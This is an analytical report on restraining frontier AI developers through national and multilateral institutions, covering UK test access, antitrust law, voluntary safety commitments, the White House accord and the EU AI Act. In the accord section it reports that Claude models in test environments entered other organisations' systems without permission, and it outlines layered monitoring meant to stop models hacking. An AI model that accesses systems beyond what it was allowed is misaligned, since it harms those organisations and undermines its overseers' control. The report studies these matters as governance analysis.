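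### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

The AI case involves a national body, not a multilateral one. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and possible misuse. It belongs to the international network of government institutes. American developers voluntarily let it examine models before release, access they gave to few other foreign public bodies.

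In late September 2026 the White House asked major developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop sharing unreleased models with the institute until American authorities had judged them secure. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the Telegraph and Politico, the White House reasoned that because the developers are American, the United States should be the first to check their systems. The companies did not object.

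LBC reported in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* that the institute lost its chance to review Claude Mythos 5.1, a new Anthropic model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic did not explain why it had withheld the model. Testing before release is valuable mainly because the developer can still correct a fault or delay the product, while a test done once the model is in use can only warn people about it.

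On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. In a speech the next day, Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. Britain had no legal right to the models, so it had to rely on persuasion. The evidence for the reversal comes mostly from the British side. In *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), Reuters noted that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to its questions.

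When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He added that he was very confident the institute could test the latest generation of models.

Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. A similar rule could be a bigger obstacle to an international inspectorate than the request about the British institute, because most of the inspectors would be foreign nationals. Unless the government exempted them, a developer that wanted to admit them might have to refuse.

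### The home-state veto

In both cases, Washington used what could be called a home-state veto. A government that never joined an international body can block the body's power over companies subject to that government's law without breaking any promise to the body.

The veto was much easier to use in AI than in mining. A mining company needs someone's permission before investors and buyers will trust its title to the metal, so Washington had to provide an alternative licence. That has taken a 1980 law, an executive order and a new application procedure, and the process is still unfinished. AI developers need no international licence, so Washington only had to ask them to stop something they were doing voluntarily, and they stopped within days. Refusing could have hurt them, especially Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

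A multilateral AI body that relied on developers' goodwill would be in the same position as the British institute. Contracts would give it more power over developers, since NORI and TOML at least had to face an inquiry and defend themselves before international judges. But the Authority's contracts bound only those two subsidiaries, so the parent company could apply to Washington through a third subsidiary that had signed nothing with the Authority. To avoid this gap, an AI body's contracts would have to cover a developer's whole corporate group.

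A government that can persuade Anthropic to withhold a model from British testers could also order it to hand the model over. The United States already does something similar for chemical plants, where the government must seek a warrant from a judge if an owner refuses to admit international inspectors. Washington can also ask developers for restraint. Six companies accepted safety controls and audits in the White House accord that same September. If the United States joined the Law of the Sea Convention and repealed the 1980 Act, TMC USA would have to return to the Authority's system or find another government outside it.

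How long such enforcement lasts depends on its legal form. Officials changed the request about the British institute twice in a few weeks without consulting Congress. If an American statute had required developers to admit the institute, the White House could not have suspended its access with a phone call. Even a statute doesn't protect access completely, since a later Congress can repeal it and an administration can enforce it weakly. But statutes can also outlast the politics that produced them. The 1980 mining law went largely unused for decades until the 2025 executive order revived it.

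### Why a few home states make the veto stronger

Suppose an industry has 20 companies of equal size, each based in a different country. If one country stays out of an international body, the body still covers 19 companies, or 95 per cent of the industry. If two countries host ten companies each and one stays out, the body covers only half. The ten companies it covers then compete with ten that face no limits, so the remaining member has a strong reason to leave as well.

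A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose among many flags. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have some of the largest registries, although most of the owners are based elsewhere. Owners can weaken international rules by choosing a lenient flag, but no single flag state can exempt most of the world's fleet. Ships also have to enter foreign ports, where other governments can detain them, as they did with oil tankers that lacked the right certificates.

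Mining companies also have some choice of home state. The Metals Company has a Canadian parent, and Canada belongs to the Authority, but the company worked through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga until an American one offered a better prospect. Its departure matters a good deal because its applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for its own future mining arm. Other contractors can still follow the Authority's rules without falling dangerously behind, because one company's mining does not immediately make another's contract worthless.

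Frontier AI is closer to the second industry. The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, so a veto by either government would leave a large part of the frontier outside the body's rules. It would also give developers in the other country a reason to race. A developer also doesn't have to bring its model to a foreign port. It can train the model in data centres at home and use it internally, so foreign governments get no natural opportunity to inspect it. Those governments could bar the company from selling its products in their countries, but that would not stop the training.

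If the United States and China both want an agreement, it would also be simpler to enforce because frontier developers have so few home states. The Seabed Authority, with 172 member states, could not keep The Metals Company inside its system. A body with only those two countries as members would cover most frontier developers, and they would find it harder to leave. A mining firm can set up a subsidiary in a new country in weeks, but a developer would have to move its chips, power supply and engineers, and its home government could restrict what leaves the country.

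## Which assumptions of state-based models fail for companies?

Most theories of institutional restraint were developed to explain why states keep or break agreements. They usually assume that the party to be restrained can consent to a rule, will still exist years later, can respond to a breach with one of its own, cares most about its security, and acts as a single unit. None of these assumptions fully fits an AI developer. Some differences make a developer harder to restrain than a state, while others make it easier.

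### Consent

A treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it. A government that dislikes a treaty can stay out, as the United States has done with the Law of the Sea Convention. Realists and institutionalists disagree mainly about how much a treaty constrains the states that join.

Companies cannot join treaties, and Chesterman notes that international organisations often strongly oppose letting private firms take part directly. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, adopted in March 2024, asked member states "and, where applicable, other stakeholders" not to use systems that put human rights at undue risk.

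A company can still consent through a contract or a public promise. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month, but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The clothing brands in Bangladesh gave unions the right to take them to arbitration, but nobody has a comparable right under the White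 House accord.

Governments can regulate companies without their consent. A treaty covers only the states that choose to join, which creates selection effects, while a statute covers every firm in the jurisdiction, including those that lobbied against it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this point in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that regulating all American frontier companies "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). An international body therefore mainly needs the consent of a company's home state.

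### Permanence

States seldom disappear, and when one does, other states usually take over its obligations. After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Russia took over its UN seat and its nuclear treaties. In May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a protocol that made them parties to START and committed them to give up nuclear weapons.

AI companies change much faster than states do. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to work free of any need for financial return, then adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money. Elon Musk signed the White House accord as head of xAI, according to Hindustan Times, but by December the White House listed SpaceX as a signatory. A lawsuit from that September names the company as SpaceXAI.

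A firm may also fail, and one that may not survive has less reason to fear later punishment. Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile opinion column. In the two-firm worked example, developers hold back as long as breaches come to light within six quarters. If each firm also has a one-in-twenty chance of failing every quarter, the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.855, and breaches must come to light within four quarters.

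Mergers are less of a problem than asset sales. If one company merges into another, the surviving company normally inherits the other's contracts and debts, but a company that buys only the assets usually does not. An AI developer's most valuable assets include its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A rule could survive a sale if it applied to whoever holds the weights or runs the data centre, not only to the company that first signed.

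Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that AI firms may move to countries with weaker rules, or threaten to move in order to deter strict oversight. The threat is weaker for frontier training than for most software businesses because chips and power supplies are hard to move.

### Reciprocity and competition law

When one state breaks a trade agreement, another can suspend its own obligations in return. The firms in the worked example deter each other similarly, by threatening to race. American competition law makes this hard for real developers, mainly because it restricts the agreement the threat is meant to protect.

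Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that under the *per se* rule, courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

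Suppose two developers agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations before July. A court could see this as a restriction on output and condemn it without considering the danger the developers wanted to avoid.

Safety might not count for much under the rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe construction, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. An expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that this decision may prevent courts from weighing gains in safety against lost competition.

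Felstead applies the law to four versions of a coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, developers pause work when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model.

| Version | What developers commit to | Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to pause when a model fails the tests | Considerable risk of being illegal *per se* |
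| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when any model fails | Still risky, but independent, objective tests might earn the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | Compliance with a law or regulation | Lawful |

A multilateral body that tested models and told its member companies when to pause would look much like the mutual auditor. If national laws required the companies to follow its instructions, the pause would be lawful. Informal government support would probably not be enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their price scheme and tacitly approved it.

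If a rival speeds up, a developer can legally do the same, provided it decides alone. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination as an illegal agreement. But speeding up makes the race more dangerous for everyone. The other developers could target the cheater alone by jointly refusing to deal with it, but that would require a further agreement, and courts can condemn group boycotts too. A cheated developer could not rely on a breach-of-contract claim either, since courts generally do not enforce contracts that violate competition law.

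### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, the day the largest AI companies endorsed a slowdown, Amodei asked in his essay for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). He added that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the US government mediated or at least enabled the discussions. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

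Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they rely almost entirely on the companies' public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The companies can answer that several executives may publicly favour a slower pace without agreeing to anything. Even if that defence succeeds, the prospect of triple damages gives other developers a reason to avoid discussing a slower pace.

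Companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large firms would use them to keep out smaller ones. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the request as a ruse. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reported that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also had doubts.

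The Department of Justice was more open. Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate work on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The department was also considering new guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* identifies a possible template, a 2014 federal statement assuring companies that they could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Similar guidance could cover dangerous flaws in AI models, but not necessarily agreements on training runs or release dates, which are much closer to what the companies compete over.

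Guidance also protects companies less than an exemption does. It describes only what the federal agencies intend to prosecute, so states and private plaintiffs can still sue, although judges may find the guidance persuasive. Companies had even less to rely on than usual in 2026, because the agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, had not replaced them. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting but only partly covers pacing, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

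The government had granted no exemption by mid-November, and most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts did not want one. They generally preferred guidance, or a letter from the Department of Justice on a specific plan. One expert asked for prompt replies to requests for such letters, and noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. That history is a good reason for caution, but developers are currently most free to cooperate on testing and least free to agree on how fast to develop AI. A national law or regulation requiring a pause would remove the antitrust problem without an exemption.

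### Motive

Realists assume that states want above all to survive. Companies also want to survive, but they answer to investors who expect a return. Holland & Knight lists fiduciary duties, which directors legally owe to the company and its shareholders, among the risks a company must manage if it joins a pacing agreement.

A company may treat a fine as a cost of business. Suppose secretly breaking a rule gives a developer a three-month lead worth $2 billion, and regulators have a one-in-four chance of discovering the breach. A $1 billion fine would cost the developer $250 million on average, and only a fine above $8 billion would make the breach unprofitable. California's law on frontier developers caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. A regulator could remove the gain more directly by ordering the developer to stop using the resulting model.

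Profit is not the only motive, however. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that the charter does not define "close" or "safety-conscious" and that helping a rival might break the Sherman Act. More recently, on 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for tighter rules, citing their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

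Sceptics think companies support rules for commercial reasons. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic would gain if governments required its competitors to accept the outside evaluators it has chosen for itself, because this would raise the competitors' costs. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, a sum a start-up could not afford. Townhall notes that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability. Liability grows with what a product does, so it would burden Anthropic more than smaller firms.

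A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of its motive, since a company worried about safety and one hoping to burden its rivals could both support audits. Support for a rule that burdened the company more than its rivals would be better evidence of concern for safety. The motive may not matter much to an outside body, because a company that wants a rule to burden its rivals still has to follow it. The danger is that such a company will help write a rule that burdens its rivals and does little for safety.

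### A single will

Theorists often treat each state as one actor, although Downs and colleagues had to consider domestic politics to explain why governments choose weak penalties. This simplification is a bigger problem when applied to AI developers, because the people who make a promise may not control whether the company keeps it.

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, the company reinstated him within days, and new directors replaced most of the board. The board had formal authority to restrain the company, but it could not do so against the combined wishes of staff and investors.

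Investors and suppliers can also undermine a developer's promises. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032, according to aicentral. If OpenAI paused its work, Microsoft might be able to continue with technology it already had, depending on their contract. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google is also one of its closest rivals. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the signing of the White House accord but did not sign it.

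Divisions within a company can also help a regulator. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" in a post with 165 million views. Townhall questions his independence because of earlier funding from a foundation with links to Anthropic's investors. Companies have much weaker means of silencing staff than governments, which can imprison an official who reveals a secret weapons programme. The accord's board committees use the same divisions, since they are meant to be independent and to receive reports from internal and external reviewers.

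### Where companies are easier to restrain

The International Court of Justice can judge a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction, but an American court does not need OpenAI's permission to hear a case against it. The court can order the company to hand over documents or stop an activity, and penalize it if it refuses. No international inspectorate has comparable power over a state.

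Courts can also punish executives personally. Under the Sherman Act, individuals face up to ten years in prison. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain, because rodents had contaminated food in a company warehouse. He had not put the food there, but he had the authority to correct the problem. He was fined only $250, but a conviction can matter more to an executive than a large fine does to a company. State AI laws mainly impose duties on companies rather than executives. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*.

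Regulators can close a bank or ground an airline by withdrawing its licence. This power does not yet exist for frontier AI in the United States, because developers do not need a licence to train a model. Some proposals in Congress would let the government suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but Congress has not passed them.

Developers also depend on chips, electricity, cloud services and customers. Singh and Reuel list ways for governments to use this dependence, including export controls, restrictions on computing power and disconnection from state-run electricity grids. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips, and in January 2025 the Biden administration added controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule containing the weight controls and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips. Chesterman uses this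 episode to show both the strength of state power and how quickly a new government can change its use.

A multilateral body has none of these powers itself and must rely on governments to exercise them. It can recommend that a regulator stop a training run, but the regulator needs legal authority to do so.

### Do AI companies act like sovereigns?

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, argue that a body that deals only with governments would be negotiating with the wrong parties. In their view, the largest AI companies are independent powers, and technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty in the digital spaces they have built. Outside China, they argue, a few companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where, and only those companies understand most of what they are creating.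 They add that governments work too slowly to keep up.

Bremmer and Suleyman want companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI, but without the full rights of states, because states act on behalf of their citizens. The companies' signatures would supply the consent that treaties now lack. But they would not solve the problems of enforcement, and Suleyman had a commercial interest in including companies like his in these talks.

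Much of the case against comparing companies to states is that companies cannot tax, imprison or seize property by force. Coroado, cited by Singh and Reuel, does not expect large technology companies to replace states, because their economic power cannot replace political power and is not necessarily meant to. But Coroado warns that rich companies may capture or ignore governments.

The history of the East India Company shows both how powerful a company can become and that a state can still restrain it. Chesterman points out that it controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army, which no AI company has. Yet the British Parliament ended its trading monopolies and in 1858 transferred its territories to the Crown. China restrained its technology companies in a campaign from 2020 to 2023. According to Chesterman, the campaign wiped trillions of dollars off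 their value and split Alibaba into six entities. He doubts that Washington or Brussels would accept such costs.

Chesterman's view lies between these two positions. He thinks states keep their leverage while a few firms make the key decisions about frontier AI. The events of 2026 fit this view better than the stronger claim about sovereignty. Anthropic and OpenAI complied when the White House asked them to stop sharing unreleased models with Britain, a request that truly independent powers could have refused. But the government was reacting to models that the companies had already chosen to build.

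Singh and Reuel object to treating the relationship as purely a contest, because governments and companies also cooperate. They distinguish four modes:

- Governments strengthen companies, for example through subsidies or protection from competition law.
- Governments weaken companies through fines, audits or export controls.
- Companies strengthen governments by supplying military tools, surveillance or economic growth.
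- Companies weaken governments by evading rules, lobbying or keeping their models secret.

Several of these relationships can exist at once. The US government, for example, has limited where developers may send their technology while helping them compete with China. The framework classifies these relationships but does not measure which influence is stronger, and Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they tested it on only a few cases from great powers. The framework does explain why a home government with ample power to enforce an international limit might still resist one, since it gains from the company's success.

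### New theory or an extra level?

Economists and political scientists study indirect control using principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose actions it cannot fully observe. In the case of AI, governments acting through an international body rely on each home state to control its developers, and each home state relies on a regulator that cannot see everything a developer does.

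This extra level deals with much of the trouble that companies cause for state-based models.

| Assumption | Why it fails for a developer | What a national regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | It cannot join a treaty | Bind it by law, even if it objects |
| Permanence | It may merge, fail or change form | Apply the rule to whoever holds the model or runs the data centre |
| Reciprocity | It may not agree limits or joint punishments with rivals | Order a pause, and leave governments to answer one another's breaches |
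| Motive | It can weigh a fine against profit | Stop the product or the training run |
| Single will | Investors, suppliers and staff may defeat its promises | Impose duties on owners and suppliers, and protect staff who report breaches |

The earlier theories then apply mostly to the agreement between governments, as scholars intended. Aviation and money-laundering rules already work at two levels, and they show the drawback. An international body that checks only whether a country has passed the right law does not learn what share of breaches the national regulator discovers or acts on. If the regulator discovers 60 per cent of breaches and acts on 70 per cent of those, for example, only 42 per cent of breaches have any consequence.

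A simple chain of principals and agents also assumes that influence runs only downwards. In AI it often runs upwards too, because governments depend on developers for expertise, economic growth and military tools, and developers help write the rules. The United States fits the role of agent poorly, because no international body can dismiss it or easily punish it. Filling these serious gaps requires an account of how a government behaves when it depends on the companies it regulates, but not a theory in which companies are sovereigns. Singh and Reuel's four modes are a start towards that account.

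A body's choice of remedy should depend on whether a government is unable or unwilling to control its developers. If it wants to control them but lacks the skill, the body can send experts and share test results. Neither would help with a government that understood the danger and wanted its developers to race anyway.

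## Have promises and rules changed what frontier developers do?

Companies have made public safety promises since 2023, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to punish breaches of one set of binding rules. The test for each promise or rule is whether it led any developer to make a significant sacrifice that it would not otherwise have made, such as delaying a model by three months, which may lose the company its lead. Publishing a policy doesn't meet that test, because it takes a large company almost no effort. Outsiders rarely know what a company had already planned, so the best evidence is often the order of events.

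### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more firms joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous flaws before release with outside help, to protect model weights from theft, and to help people recognise AI-generated content. They faced no deadline or penalty. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

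*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and public evidence of compliance. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores measure disclosure, so the 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights and had good reasons not to describe how. The scores also leave out what each company was doing before it signed. If one firm scores 80 per cent but would have scored 75 without the promise, and another scores 40 but would have scored 10, the promise had much more effect on the second.

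The promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more later, including a few from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. Keeping this last promise could be very costly.

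Twelve of the 20 companies had published frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without such a threshold, it is hard to show that a company has broken its promise to stop.

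Some companies also published late. xAI published only a draft before the February 2025 deadline, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before publishing any safety documentation for it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Neither company faced a formal penalty, because the commitments included none.

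### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Several safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival does not match them. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase them. It would also have to announce the adjustment.

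Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the danger. In return, it promised to press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote no explicit exemption of this kind, but it argued in its 2025 framework that some protections would be worth much less if other developers did not adopt them.

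In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its original 2023 policy, which was not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a promise to delay development only if Anthropic was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company did add regular public reports on the risks of its models.

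There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. In the two-firm worked example, a firm that holds back while its rival races earns nothing, so an unconditional promise to hold back would be unwise and probably not believable. A promise to hold back as long as others do can support cooperation, as the threat to race does in that example.

The least careful competitor can trigger a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a risky model without proper ones. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing such a model in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If the company then relaxes its own safeguards, it may give the next company grounds to do the same. The company that wants to use the clause also judges whether a rival has fallen short.

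### The White House accord

President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a series of security incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models, running in test environments, entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

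Its four layers of control cover both training and deployment. The first should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, with particular attention to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It should also keep models from hacking into systems. The other three layers, which are the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee, check the first and make sure any problems are fixed.

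Under the White House AI accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which reproduces much of the text. A weak control that works exactly as the company designed it would therefore pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards.

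On 3 December the companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. But they remain free to leave, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

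Opinions of the accord differ mostly over whether it is a first step or a substitute for regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a significant positive step". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation but thought it left some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

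According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the first hacking incidents. If so, OpenAI lacked a way to make executives act on warnings, and a second internal team would not necessarily provide one. The independent board committee might, since it would receive the reports directly, but the companies have set only a loose target date for its first meeting.

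The accord would probably change most at the signatories with the fewest outside checks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already worked with METR and with the British institute that tests models before release, so hiring an auditor is a smaller change for them. In the first week of December it was too early to look for any effect, because the first deadline was more than three weeks away.

That same week, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the ten principles, which grew out of the meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland two months earlier. The companies promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. According to LaCasse, it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Wording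 this broad would also make a breach hard to prove.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is the only binding regime covering many countries that acts on developers directly. Under Article 2, it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, 2026). General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks.

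All providers of such models must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, have a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. That threshold is a hundredth of the limit in the hypothetical agreement between five governments, and the data centre in that example would reach it in about 28 hours.

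The Act does not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop it, and its duties mostly apply only when a company offers the model to others. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal work that is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. That could exempt a model that a developer uses privately to speed up its own research, and this kind of use is one of the main things rivals would want an outsider to check.

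Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (European Office of Cyprus, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules:

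- It can demand documents and information from a provider.
- If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary.
- It can require a provider to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same limit for ignoring a request for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* confirms, though Christoph gives a maximum of 1 per cent.

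A fine of that size may not deter a company in a close race. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million. In the earlier example of a secret breach, only a fine above $8 billion made a three-month lead unprofitable. Withdrawing the model from a market as large as the EU would hurt the developer more, though it could still use the model elsewhere.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties and enforcement dates for general-purpose models did not change, though many people took the amendment for a general delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, explains that it postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI by 12 or 16 months and added two prohibited practices. The AI Office gained some authority, and more work for the same staff, because it now has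 sole responsibility for overseeing AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

### Who signed the code of practice

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how to meet the Article 55 duties. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and prove compliance in other ways. According to Christoph, they can also expect more requests for information under the Commission's guidelines.

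The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. Three of the best-known Chinese developers, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

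| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

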